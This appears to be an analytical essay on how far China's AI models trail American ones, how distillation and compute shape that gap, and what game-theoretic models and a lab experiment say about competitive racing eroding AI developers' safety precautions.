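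The newest figures are slightly larger. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published in December 2026 by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, put the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could grow to nine months, because American companies have made distillation harder and the US government has restricted chip rental. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. But Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests in a way that somewhat disadvantaged Chinese models, and converting the 18-point difference into months requires knowing how fast scores rise.

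Nearly all these estimates measure how long ago American models could first do what Chinese models can do now. Strictly, the lead is the time China will need to reach today's American level, which could be longer if catching up has become harder.

### Why Stanford found only 2.7%

Stanford's 2026 AI Index compares scores from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, 2.7% more than the 1,464 points of ByteDance's best model (The Next Web, 2026).

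That percentage means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Arena scores work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two players matters. The usual formula gives the chance that voters prefer the higher-rated model:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

So Claude would win about 56% of the votes. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 1.6%, but Claude would still win the same share. Voters also tend to ask everyday questions that several models can answer well, so their votes are weak evidence of which model could carry out a week of research.

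The Next Web contrasts the 2.7% gap in Arena scores with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. The gap did narrow, but these figures can't show by how much because they measure different things. SPAR (2026), a research project that compared 447 models, found that the measured gap between the countries varies nearly fivefold depending on the metric. It also found that laboratories report scores about five percentage points higher than independent testers do, and that this discrepancy doesn't differ significantly between American and Chinese laboratories.

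### What computing power alone would predict

Six or seven months is a surprisingly short gap, given how much more computing power American companies have. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated how far behind China would be based on compute alone, and both ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours rely on that estimate.

IFP starts with the ratio. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling is worth a little over three months:

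13 months ÷ 4 doublings = 3.25 months per doubling

IFP then estimates, from evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation shortens the American lead by about 6.5 months. According to 80,000 Hours, that is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Their 16-fold disadvantage becomes fourfold, or two doublings, and the expected lead falls from 13 months to 6.5, almost exactly the gap that tests show.

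The match is encouraging, but all the inputs are uncertain, and the ratio of 16 depends on what one counts. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about five to one. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage in the production of new computing power at about 50 to one.

Converting a compute advantage into months of lead is harder still. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, compared with 11 months at IFP's rate. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects only three to six months from a fivefold advantage, compared with seven and a half at IFP's rate. One reason is that each country's chips are divided among many companies and uses, so a national total overstates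 the compute any one laboratory can put into a model.

These uncertainties affect how much to attribute to distillation. If unreleased models make the true gap nine months, and compute alone would put China 13 months behind, then distillation and everything else that helps China shorten the gap by four months in total. ChinaTalk's author accepts the longer gap and also suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months from American advances. Both can be true only if China would be more than 15 months behind without that help, but the same article puts that figure at 13 to 14 months. IFP's estimate is the best available, but it is rough.

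### How China drafts behind American laboratories

Besides distilling American models, Chinese developers can save money by waiting. American laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. Months later, suppliers often sell the same material more widely and at a much lower price. Chinese developers can also copy methods that American companies have shown to work, and learn of promising techniques from researchers' blogs or through social circles in San Francisco. Spies can also steal secrets or the model itself.

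Chinese companies also depend on American chips, which they buy, smuggle or rent. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips. They carried their training data in suitcases, 15 hard drives in each, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

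Distillation has become more useful as American companies have changed how they train their models. They now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A model may try a hard problem many times before it finds a solution, and each attempt uses compute. A company distilling the model can skip the failed attempts and train on the solution. DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a popular mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, though matching a frontier model takes far more data.

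Chinese companies have collected data from American models on a large scale. Toner (2026) noted in Senate testimony that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported distillation by Chinese companies, in breach of their terms of service. Anthropic's February report covered 16 million exchanges, about 13 million of them from MiniMax, which concentrated on coding. By September, Anthropic had reported more than 180 million messages from five companies over five months, and it attributed over 151 million exchanges in three months to Alibaba.

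Most of these numbers come from Anthropic, which wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. Chinese documents give some independent support. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company filings and government documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work.

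It is less clear how much this copying has helped to narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the campaigns described in Anthropic's first report had very mixed effects, and notes that most distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing data.

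Beren (2026), who works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, says in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains. Chinese companies could pay human experts to write the data instead, but they prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and quicker. If he is right, cutting off their access to distillation would raise their costs and slow them down, but they would keep some of their gains.

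In July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and he acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. This suggests that distillation helps a good deal, at least for a company with ByteDance's resources. Zhang's reason, as paraphrased by the Chinese outlet LatePost, was that copying would let ByteDance keep closing the gap but make it hard to get ahead. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that without distillation the overall gap could almost double.

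Better evidence may come soon. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious accounts, and Anthropic says early results suggest that distillers are getting 90–99% less data. But ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Coding ability is especially hard to protect because customers have to see what the model does to their files, and anyone can check the result by running the code. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train on the model's actions without seeing its reasoning.

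### Whether China simply uses its chips better

The rival explanation for China's progress is that a shortage of chips has led its engineers to get more out of the chips they have. Some evidence supports this. DeepSeek developed a method called multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese laboratories with leading the world in research on efficiency.

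Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a method that halves the cost of training, American laboratories can use it too, and they still have 16 times the compute. China could overtake them through efficiency only by finding improvements faster and keeping them secret. Epoch's Anson Ho sees little reason to expect that from companies with fewer chips, because efficiency research itself takes many experiments. Chinese companies have also published much of their best work. Their engineering helps explain how they stay close, but it doesn't give them an obvious way to get ahead.

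### Which leads matter

A lead in models is different from a lead in compute. A company with few chips can devote enough of them to training one strong model that does well on benchmarks, but this leaves fewer for experiments and for customers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes this point about export controls, which affect a whole industry more than any single training run.

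America's lead in the chips themselves looks more durable. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform about 2 million billion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's R200 can perform 50 million billion when running a model. Huawei has had to get most of its high-speed memory from abroad or from stockpiles. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and it is not allowed to sell those machines to China. Chinese hardware is improving, though. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the network linking Huawei's chips at less than half the speed of Nvidia's, whereas the standard connection on an earlier Huawei chip was more than ten times slower.

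China's advantages in electricity, manufacturing and robots would be less important if AI begins to accelerate its own development, because models and compute would then matter most. If AI instead changes the world by spreading through factories and armies, deployment and robotics could matter as much as having the best model.

Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, thinks China is counting on the second case and is willing to accept models a year or two behind. This strategy could work as long as both countries' models remain roughly the same kind of tool, but it would fail if American models became superintelligent first.

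### Six beliefs about China, and what benchmarks leave out

Qian thinks people in the American debate confuse these leads. She describes six beliefs that make China look closer than it is. Three are about the inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three are about the results (commercial success, the use of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy). She argues that in each area people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for capabilities, or a few striking examples for the whole country.

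Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones. The belief that China is winning back talent is based on famous researchers who have returned from America. China also has a large electricity supply, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't make up for the chips China lacks.

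Being a surveillance state does not necessarily give China more data for training AI. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, and China's big online platforms are closed to outside crawlers, so American and Chinese developers start with much the same Western internet. Specialised data for later training is increasingly important, and Qian thinks the Chinese industry that supplies it is at a very early stage.

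Her case is weaker on the other three beliefs, because China has real strengths there. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, and Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* reports that these are gaining users even in the United States because they come close to frontier performance at a fraction of the price. The Chinese scholar Xiao, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, adds that the gap has narrowed most in applied and multilingual tasks. Revenue is an exception, since China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, by 80,000 Hours' count.

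A ranking of the best models doesn't measure this kind of success. A factory owner who wants a machine to recognise faulty parts doesn't need a model that can prove theorems, and may reasonably choose one that is six months older and much cheaper. China's success with such customers is a good reason to worry about markets, but it doesn't bring China closer to building superintelligence first.

### How large a lead would be enough

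Nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, so she looked at the policies favoured there, which imply that a larger lead is always better. She doubts that better measurements would settle the question, because she thinks the demand for a larger lead comes more from anxiety about China than from benchmarks, and higher model scores won't reassure people who feel threatened by Chinese factories.

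Anthropic has at least given a figure, a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If IFP is right, stopping distillation completely would bring the lead to about 13 months, barely within that range, and reaching 24 would require a far larger advantage in compute. Whether even 24 months would be enough depends on how long the safety work would take. Lifland thinks that work needs years of slower progress, and would probably consider 24 months too short.

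## How competition cuts safety time: the formal models

A lead gives a developer time for safety work only if it can risk letting its rivals catch up. Economists and philosophers have studied when this is possible using game-theoretic models, in which each developer does what is best for itself given what its rivals are doing. In an equilibrium, no developer would gain by changing only its own choice. These models are useful because the modeller has to write down every assumption, so a critic can change one and check whether the conclusion still holds. They can't be used to determine how dangerous AI is.

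### Enmity and the cost of a narrow lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

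A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its closest follower by a gap D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing safety just below s − D, and its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s. The follower values that outcome at 1 − e, so it expects s(1 − e). It will let the leader win as long as

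s(1 − e) ≥ s − D

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader can therefore afford safety of D/e, up to the maximum of 1. If it took any more care, the follower would do better to cut its own precautions and overtake.

With a skill gap of 0.2 and enmity (how much the teams dread each other's success) of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the gap stays the same but enmity falls to 0.25, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20%. If enmity instead rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 80%.

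Arguing that it matters enormously who wins can make the race more dangerous, because e rises if the competitors believe the argument. The argument might still be correct, since a rival's victory could be terrible. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in this derivation the follower's enmity limits the leader, because the follower decides whether to overtake. An American laboratory with no enmity toward anyone would still have to cut its precautions if a Chinese rival dreaded its victory.

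The formula also supports the case for lengthening the leader's lead, because doubling D increases safety as much as halving e. But changing one may change the other. Suppose a government lengthens its companies' lead by half, from 0.2 to 0.3, using measures that also raise the rival's enmity by half, from 0.5 to 0.75. The leader can still maintain safety of only 0.4.

### Information and the number of teams

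Teams may know less about each other than this. In the model, chance gives each team a capability somewhere between zero and a maximum, and the higher the maximum, the more skill counts compared with cutting corners. With a maximum of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
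| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability, because chance then decides most of the contest and a small cut in precautions barely improves a team's odds. When each team knows only its own capability, the strong teams give up some of their advantage to be safer. That brings the teams' scores closer together, so a team can overtake more rivals with a small cut in precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the danger depends on how close the top two teams are.

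More teams usually make the race more dangerous, as the table suggests. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks with safety, and with many teams competing, a weak one is unlikely to win. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, merging them where possible, and favouring lines of research where carelessness gains little speed.

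In the previous model, each team chooses once and then the race is over. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead models a population of developers who copy whatever strategy has been succeeding. Careless developers work faster than careful ones but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers' behavior depends heavily on how near the prize is.

Take a prize that is close and worth far more than anything a developer can earn on the way, and suppose carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast. If everyone is careless, the prize arrives 1.5 times as quickly, but the setback destroys part of its expected value. The developers as a group do better by being careful if

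1.5 × (1 − risk of a setback) < 1

which means a risk above 33%. An individual developer faces a different calculation. A careless one takes the whole prize from a careful rival and half of it from another careless one, while a careful developer gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. Carelessness therefore keeps spreading until the risk passes 78%. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off careful and nearly everyone ends up careless, so regulation would help.

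When the risk is above 78%, self-interest is enough to keep developers careful. When it is below 33%, Han and colleagues find that safety rules would do more harm than good, but their analysis counts only the developers' own gains and losses, so a risk worth taking for the industry could still be a bad one for everyone else. When the prize is distant, steady earnings along the way matter more than winning it, and careful developers usually do well, as do those who start out careful and then copy their rival's last move. Believing that the prize is near may therefore be enough to make developers careless.

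### What a month of delay costs

The economist Gan (2026) expresses the pressure to race in months in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In his model, three laboratories go through a takeoff at once, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research, uses another 5% for safety research and serves customers with the rest. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, they compete for a commercial prize, and finishing the takeoff early improves a laboratory's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

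Delay makes catastrophe less likely because safety knowledge builds up. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would otherwise have been. But each additional month also means another month of living with whatever dangerous systems already exist. The value of a month is the net reduction in hazard from waiting one month longer. A value of 1% lowers the risk of catastrophe by roughly one percentage point when the risk is small. A racing laboratory will accept another month of delay only if the value of that month is at least

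Nr + k(N − 1)p

Here N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later. The contest sensitivity, k, measures how strongly the market favours whoever arrives first. At k = 0.075, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The prize share, p, is the fraction of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. Laboratories keep the rest whether they win or lose.

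Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25%, k at 0.075 and p at 0.5. A laboratory that arrives a month late loses 0.25% to discounting. Its chance of winning the prize also falls, from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which costs it 2.5% of what it expected to earn. The month therefore costs it 2.75% altogether. But when one laboratory out of three slows down, only its own third of the industry's danger falls. A month must therefore be worth three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before the laboratory will wait. The formula gives the same answer:

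3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%

A common rule changes the calculation because everyone slows down together. Nobody loses ground in the contest, and the whole danger falls instead of a third of it. Only the discounting is left, so a month is worth waiting for if its value is at least 0.25%, about one thirty-third of what a racing laboratory demands. These are the results for takeoff as a whole:

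| Situation | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that allows at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 15 months | 81% |

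The common rule cuts capability research from 50% of computing power to 0.06%. Takeoff still takes less than four times as long, because computing power doubles every six months and a laboratory that waits has far more of it at each later stage. Halving research from 50% to 25% delays the end of takeoff by only about four months. The year's delay in the fourth row is longer than most estimates of the American lead over China, yet it still leaves a 47% risk in this scenario.

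As the number of laboratories grows, a month of delay must be worth more before each will accept it. The minimum is 5% with two laboratories, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. It rises because each new rival gives a laboratory another competitor to take the prize from and reduces its share of the total danger. This assumes that a newcomer doesn't add to the industry's danger at a given speed. If every laboratory adds its own fixed amount of danger, existing ones may slow down when another joins, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five.

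A laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk by only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. When one of the three cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If every laboratory has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the race speeds up, because each month of delay then reduces the risk by less. The risk falls only to 54%, compared with 4% when the same budget is combined with a common limit on speed. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord of September 2026, which asks companies for audits but does not limit speed.

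A less expected remedy is for every laboratory to publish its capability findings immediately. Each laboratory's research would then advance everyone's systems and endanger everyone equally, so nobody could get ahead by doing more of it. In the model, laboratories would slow down as much as under a common rule. Gan warns that in practice publication takes time, laboratories would keep some research private, and foreign rivals would read the rest.

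### How much weight the figures can bear

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He then chose k to make racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, so the model is not evidence that laboratories will race this hard. He calculated the 69 months, the 6% and the other cases in the table.

The results depend heavily on how risky racing is assumed to be. If racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the assumed risk is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the race at all, because discounting and the shared danger would already push laboratories to go faster than that level of risk implies.

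In the table, removing the contest for the prize cuts the risk from 75% to 12%. If the contest continued but each laboratory had to count all the danger its own research adds, the risk would fall to 33%. The two incentives multiply each other, so how much of the gap each one explains depends on which one Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the main scenario and 44% in the milder one.

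The result also depends on safety research building up knowledge over time. If it did not, waiting would only add months of exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. Gan also stops counting danger when takeoff ends, which assumes that AI that surpasses every human scientist is safe from then on. If the danger continued, the total risk in every row of the table would be higher.

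### When rivals can hold each other back

In Gan's model, laboratories choose a speed and keep to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Each can advance its capability at any speed from 0, a pause, to 1, the maximum. The safety threshold, which represents alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g that is less than 1. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits is possible only when the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap between them widens.

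A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate a and shrink with its rival's capability at a smaller rate b. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at a − b. If both advance only as fast as safety does, profits grow more slowly, at g(a − b), but neither firm runs any risk.

To compare the two, start with the firms tied at the safety threshold. If firms discount future profits at rate r, a stream of profits that grows at rate x is worth 1 ÷ (r − x) times its present level. A constant risk of disaster works like extra discounting. The danger in a race may rise over time, so Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, h, the constant risk that would cost the firms just as much. That gives

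pacing: 1 ÷ (r − g(a − b))

racing: 1 ÷ (r + h − (a − b))

Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller, which happens when

h > (1 − g)(a − b)

The left-hand side is the extra risk from racing, and the right-hand side is the extra growth. In one example, a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5, r = 3 and h = 0.9. The extra growth is only 0.5, so pacing is better, with a value of 0.40 against 0.34 for racing.

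That doesn't guarantee that the firms will pace. If a firm's rival will race whatever happens, the firm can't protect itself from the rival's progress by slowing down. It would only give up its own growth, which is worth (1 − g)a, or 1 in this example. The hazard is lower, at 0.9, so racing is the firm's best reply. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that if a slight leader slows down at the safety threshold, lets such a rival draw level and then starts racing again, it ends up a little worse off than if it had raced from the start.

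Three situations are therefore possible:

| Effective hazard | In the example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| Between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a | 0.5 to 1 | Both are equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and all-out racing is not |

When the hazard is in the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, and a credible assurance could be enough to stop the race. When the hazard is low, an assurance wouldn't be enough, because each firm would gain by breaking its word even if the other kept its own. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so a hazard they treat as low may be far too high for the public.

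Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier because firms give up less growth by keeping level with it. If g rises to 0.9 in the example, the two cutoffs fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and from 1 to 0.2. Starting late makes pacing harder. Firms slightly above the safety threshold will pause until safety catches up, but firms far above it would lose too much by waiting, so they race on.

### Hidden progress and permanent stops

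The American companies' habit of holding back their best models makes mutual restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay of length L. A firm that secretly races at speed 1 while its rival paces at speed g builds up a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival notices. With a delay of six months and g of 0.5, the cheater gains a lead worth three months of progress at full speed. The rival then starts racing too but can't catch up, so the cheater keeps its lead until a disaster occurs.

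In the middle range, pacing can therefore last only if the delay is short enough. The delay makes no difference at the two extremes, where firms either can't sustain pacing at all or can sustain it however late the news arrives. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from revealing their internal progress before release, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as METR, which measures the abilities of AI models.

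At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins from this exchange. They wrote it two months before their other paper, and its model differs in two important ways. A firm that stops can never restart, and danger comes only from advancing the technology, so the danger ends once every firm has stopped.

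If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at the point where the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because the added danger of continuing alone would outweigh the profit. Competition can still take both firms further than a monopolist would go.

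If news of a stop travels slowly, the firms may race until disaster instead. The first firm to stop stays where it is while its rival keeps advancing, which takes profits from the firm that stopped and prolongs the danger. In one example the hazard is 1, a is 0.5, b is 0.25 and r is 0.1. If news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. If it arrives faster, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm still prefers the other to stop first, so they may go somewhat too far.

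The danger is greater when each firm thinks its rival may be irrational and never stop. In the same example, suppose each firm believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Rational firms can still stop together if news takes three units of time to arrive, but if it takes one unit, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster news shortens the wait for proof that the rival has stopped, so neither firm is willing to stop without that proof. If news takes half a unit, stopping becomes possible again, because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow almost immediately. Better monitoring could therefore increase the risk of disaster until news arrives fast enough for a firm to be willing to stop first.

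### Where the models disagree

The models give opposite results when competitors fear each other's success. For Armstrong and colleagues, more enmity always means less safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the more harm a rival's progress does (a larger b), the lower the hazard needed for pacing. A firm in that model can't get ahead of an equal rival that sees what it is doing and responds, so the more the two hurt each other, the less they gain by advancing together and the less they lose by pacing together. Fear of a rival is therefore a reason to race if a firm has a chance of getting ahead, and otherwise a reason to make an agreement.

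The papers also differ on whether information makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy does. In Armstrong's model, teams choose once, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep adjusting their speed, so they can use information to detect cheating. Real laboratories adjust all the time, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. But in *Racing to Ruin*, where firms also watch and respond to each other, faster news can still do harm when trust is low.

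The same difference explains why Gan thinks voluntary restraint would collapse and Fudenberg and Koh think it can sometimes last. In Gan's model, laboratories fix their research shares in advance, so none can punish a rival that speeds up. He acknowledges that more flexible strategies could change the result. Fudenberg and Koh's conditions for pacing, however, cover only two firms. The United States alone has five leading companies, each of which would have to watch the other four.

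Whether a longer lead makes the leader more careful depends crucially on what the model assumes the leader wants. Armstrong's leader wants only to finish first, so it uses its entire margin for safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, every further advance brings more profit, so when the hazard is low the leader races no matter how far ahead it is. When the firms do pace themselves from the safety threshold, the leader slows down and lets its rival catch up. A leader that always wants a larger lead, as Qian thinks Washington does, would resemble the profit-seeking firm much more than Armstrong's team, and a longer lead might not make it any more careful.

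The models also differ on how greater danger affects the race. In the main versions of both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, a more dangerous technology makes firms more willing to hold back. But in an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, the existing danger remains after everyone stops, as it might if dangerous systems were already in use, so stopping helps only if it prevents further danger. A higher level of danger then prolongs the race, because firms that are likely to lose everything anyway have less to protect.

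All the models that include a hazard assume that the competitors know and agree on its size, but real developers and governments don't. A company that thinks the risk is small will behave like a firm in the racing-only range, even if the true hazard is high enough to make pacing more profitable for it. Its rival may judge the danger correctly and still race, because it expects the first company to race.

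## What experiments and the laboratories' conduct show

In an experiment where people raced for money, they seemed to respond more to their rival's actions than to the size of the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their safety policies with rivals in mind, yet in 2026 both stopped some of their training without waiting for others to do the same.

### An experimental race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some failed a comprehension test or ran out of time, and 340 finished. Each played against a stranger, and both had to imagine that they represented rival companies in a technological race.

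In every round the two players chose a safe or an unsafe step at the same time. A safe step moved a player forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5. Unsafe steps also earned more points straight away: 2.4 if the rival played safe and 2 if the rival played unsafe, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe step. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

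Unsafe steps carried the risk of a setback, in which a player who had won or tied lost everything earned in the race. This risk rose in proportion to the share of unsafe steps, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player in the 60% group who took unsafe steps half the time therefore ran a 30% risk.

These rules make a little carelessness very profitable. A race was likely to last about nine rounds, and over nine rounds a player could expect roughly these earnings:

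| How the two players behave | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe step against a rival who always plays safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both always play unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always safe against a rival who always plays unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A single unsafe step is enough to beat a careful rival and take the whole prize. If both players are always careless, they tie, just as two careful players do. When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, two careless players do much worse than two careful ones, which is the trap that the formal models describe. When the maximum is 10%, they do no worse.

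### What the players responded to

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, so that readers could tell planned tests from patterns noticed afterwards. Those predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% took unsafe steps about as often as players facing 60%. The researchers also measured each person's taste for risk by offering a choice of six gambles, but this didn't predict who would play unsafely.

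The researchers added the 10% group only after seeing how the first players behaved. People in that group took more unsafe steps than people in the other two groups, though the difference was modest and only just statistically significant. Players may therefore have distinguished a small risk from a large one, but not distinguished much between two large ones.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. The odds that a player would choose an unsafe step were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe step as after a safe one. In a more detailed analysis, the odds ratio was 1.9 for players who were level with their rival and had just played safe. The statistical method that the researchers had registered in advance gave a ratio of only 1.3, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

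Copying an unsafe rival was also sensible. A player who stayed safe against a rival who was always unsafe could expect about 5 points, which is less than they could expect from matching the rival at any level of risk. The players may simply have understood the game, which would fit the economists' assumption that competitors follow their incentives.

There is less evidence for the claim in the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose unsafe next. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048, against the usual limit of 0.05) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just taken an unsafe step, those further ahead seem to have been more likely to take another, which fear of falling behind doesn't easily explain.

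Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation. The simulation matched the players' behavior best when higher earnings had only a weak influence on which strategies spread, which suggests that much of their behavior was probably noise. They warn that their findings about rivals and position are associations, because each step depends on everything both players have done before.

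### What a game for small stakes can show

Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes and could win at most £5 more. The experiment still shows that people with no shareholders, ideology or grudge against their rival can begin matching each other's risks within a few rounds, so a race can become dangerous even if nobody in it is unusually reckless.

The experiment can't show how much competition increased risk-taking, because no participant developed the technology without a rival. A setback also hurt only the participant who had taken the risk, whereas a loss of control over AI could hurt everyone. Companies might be less careful when strangers would bear most of the harm, or more careful because the possible harm is so much greater.

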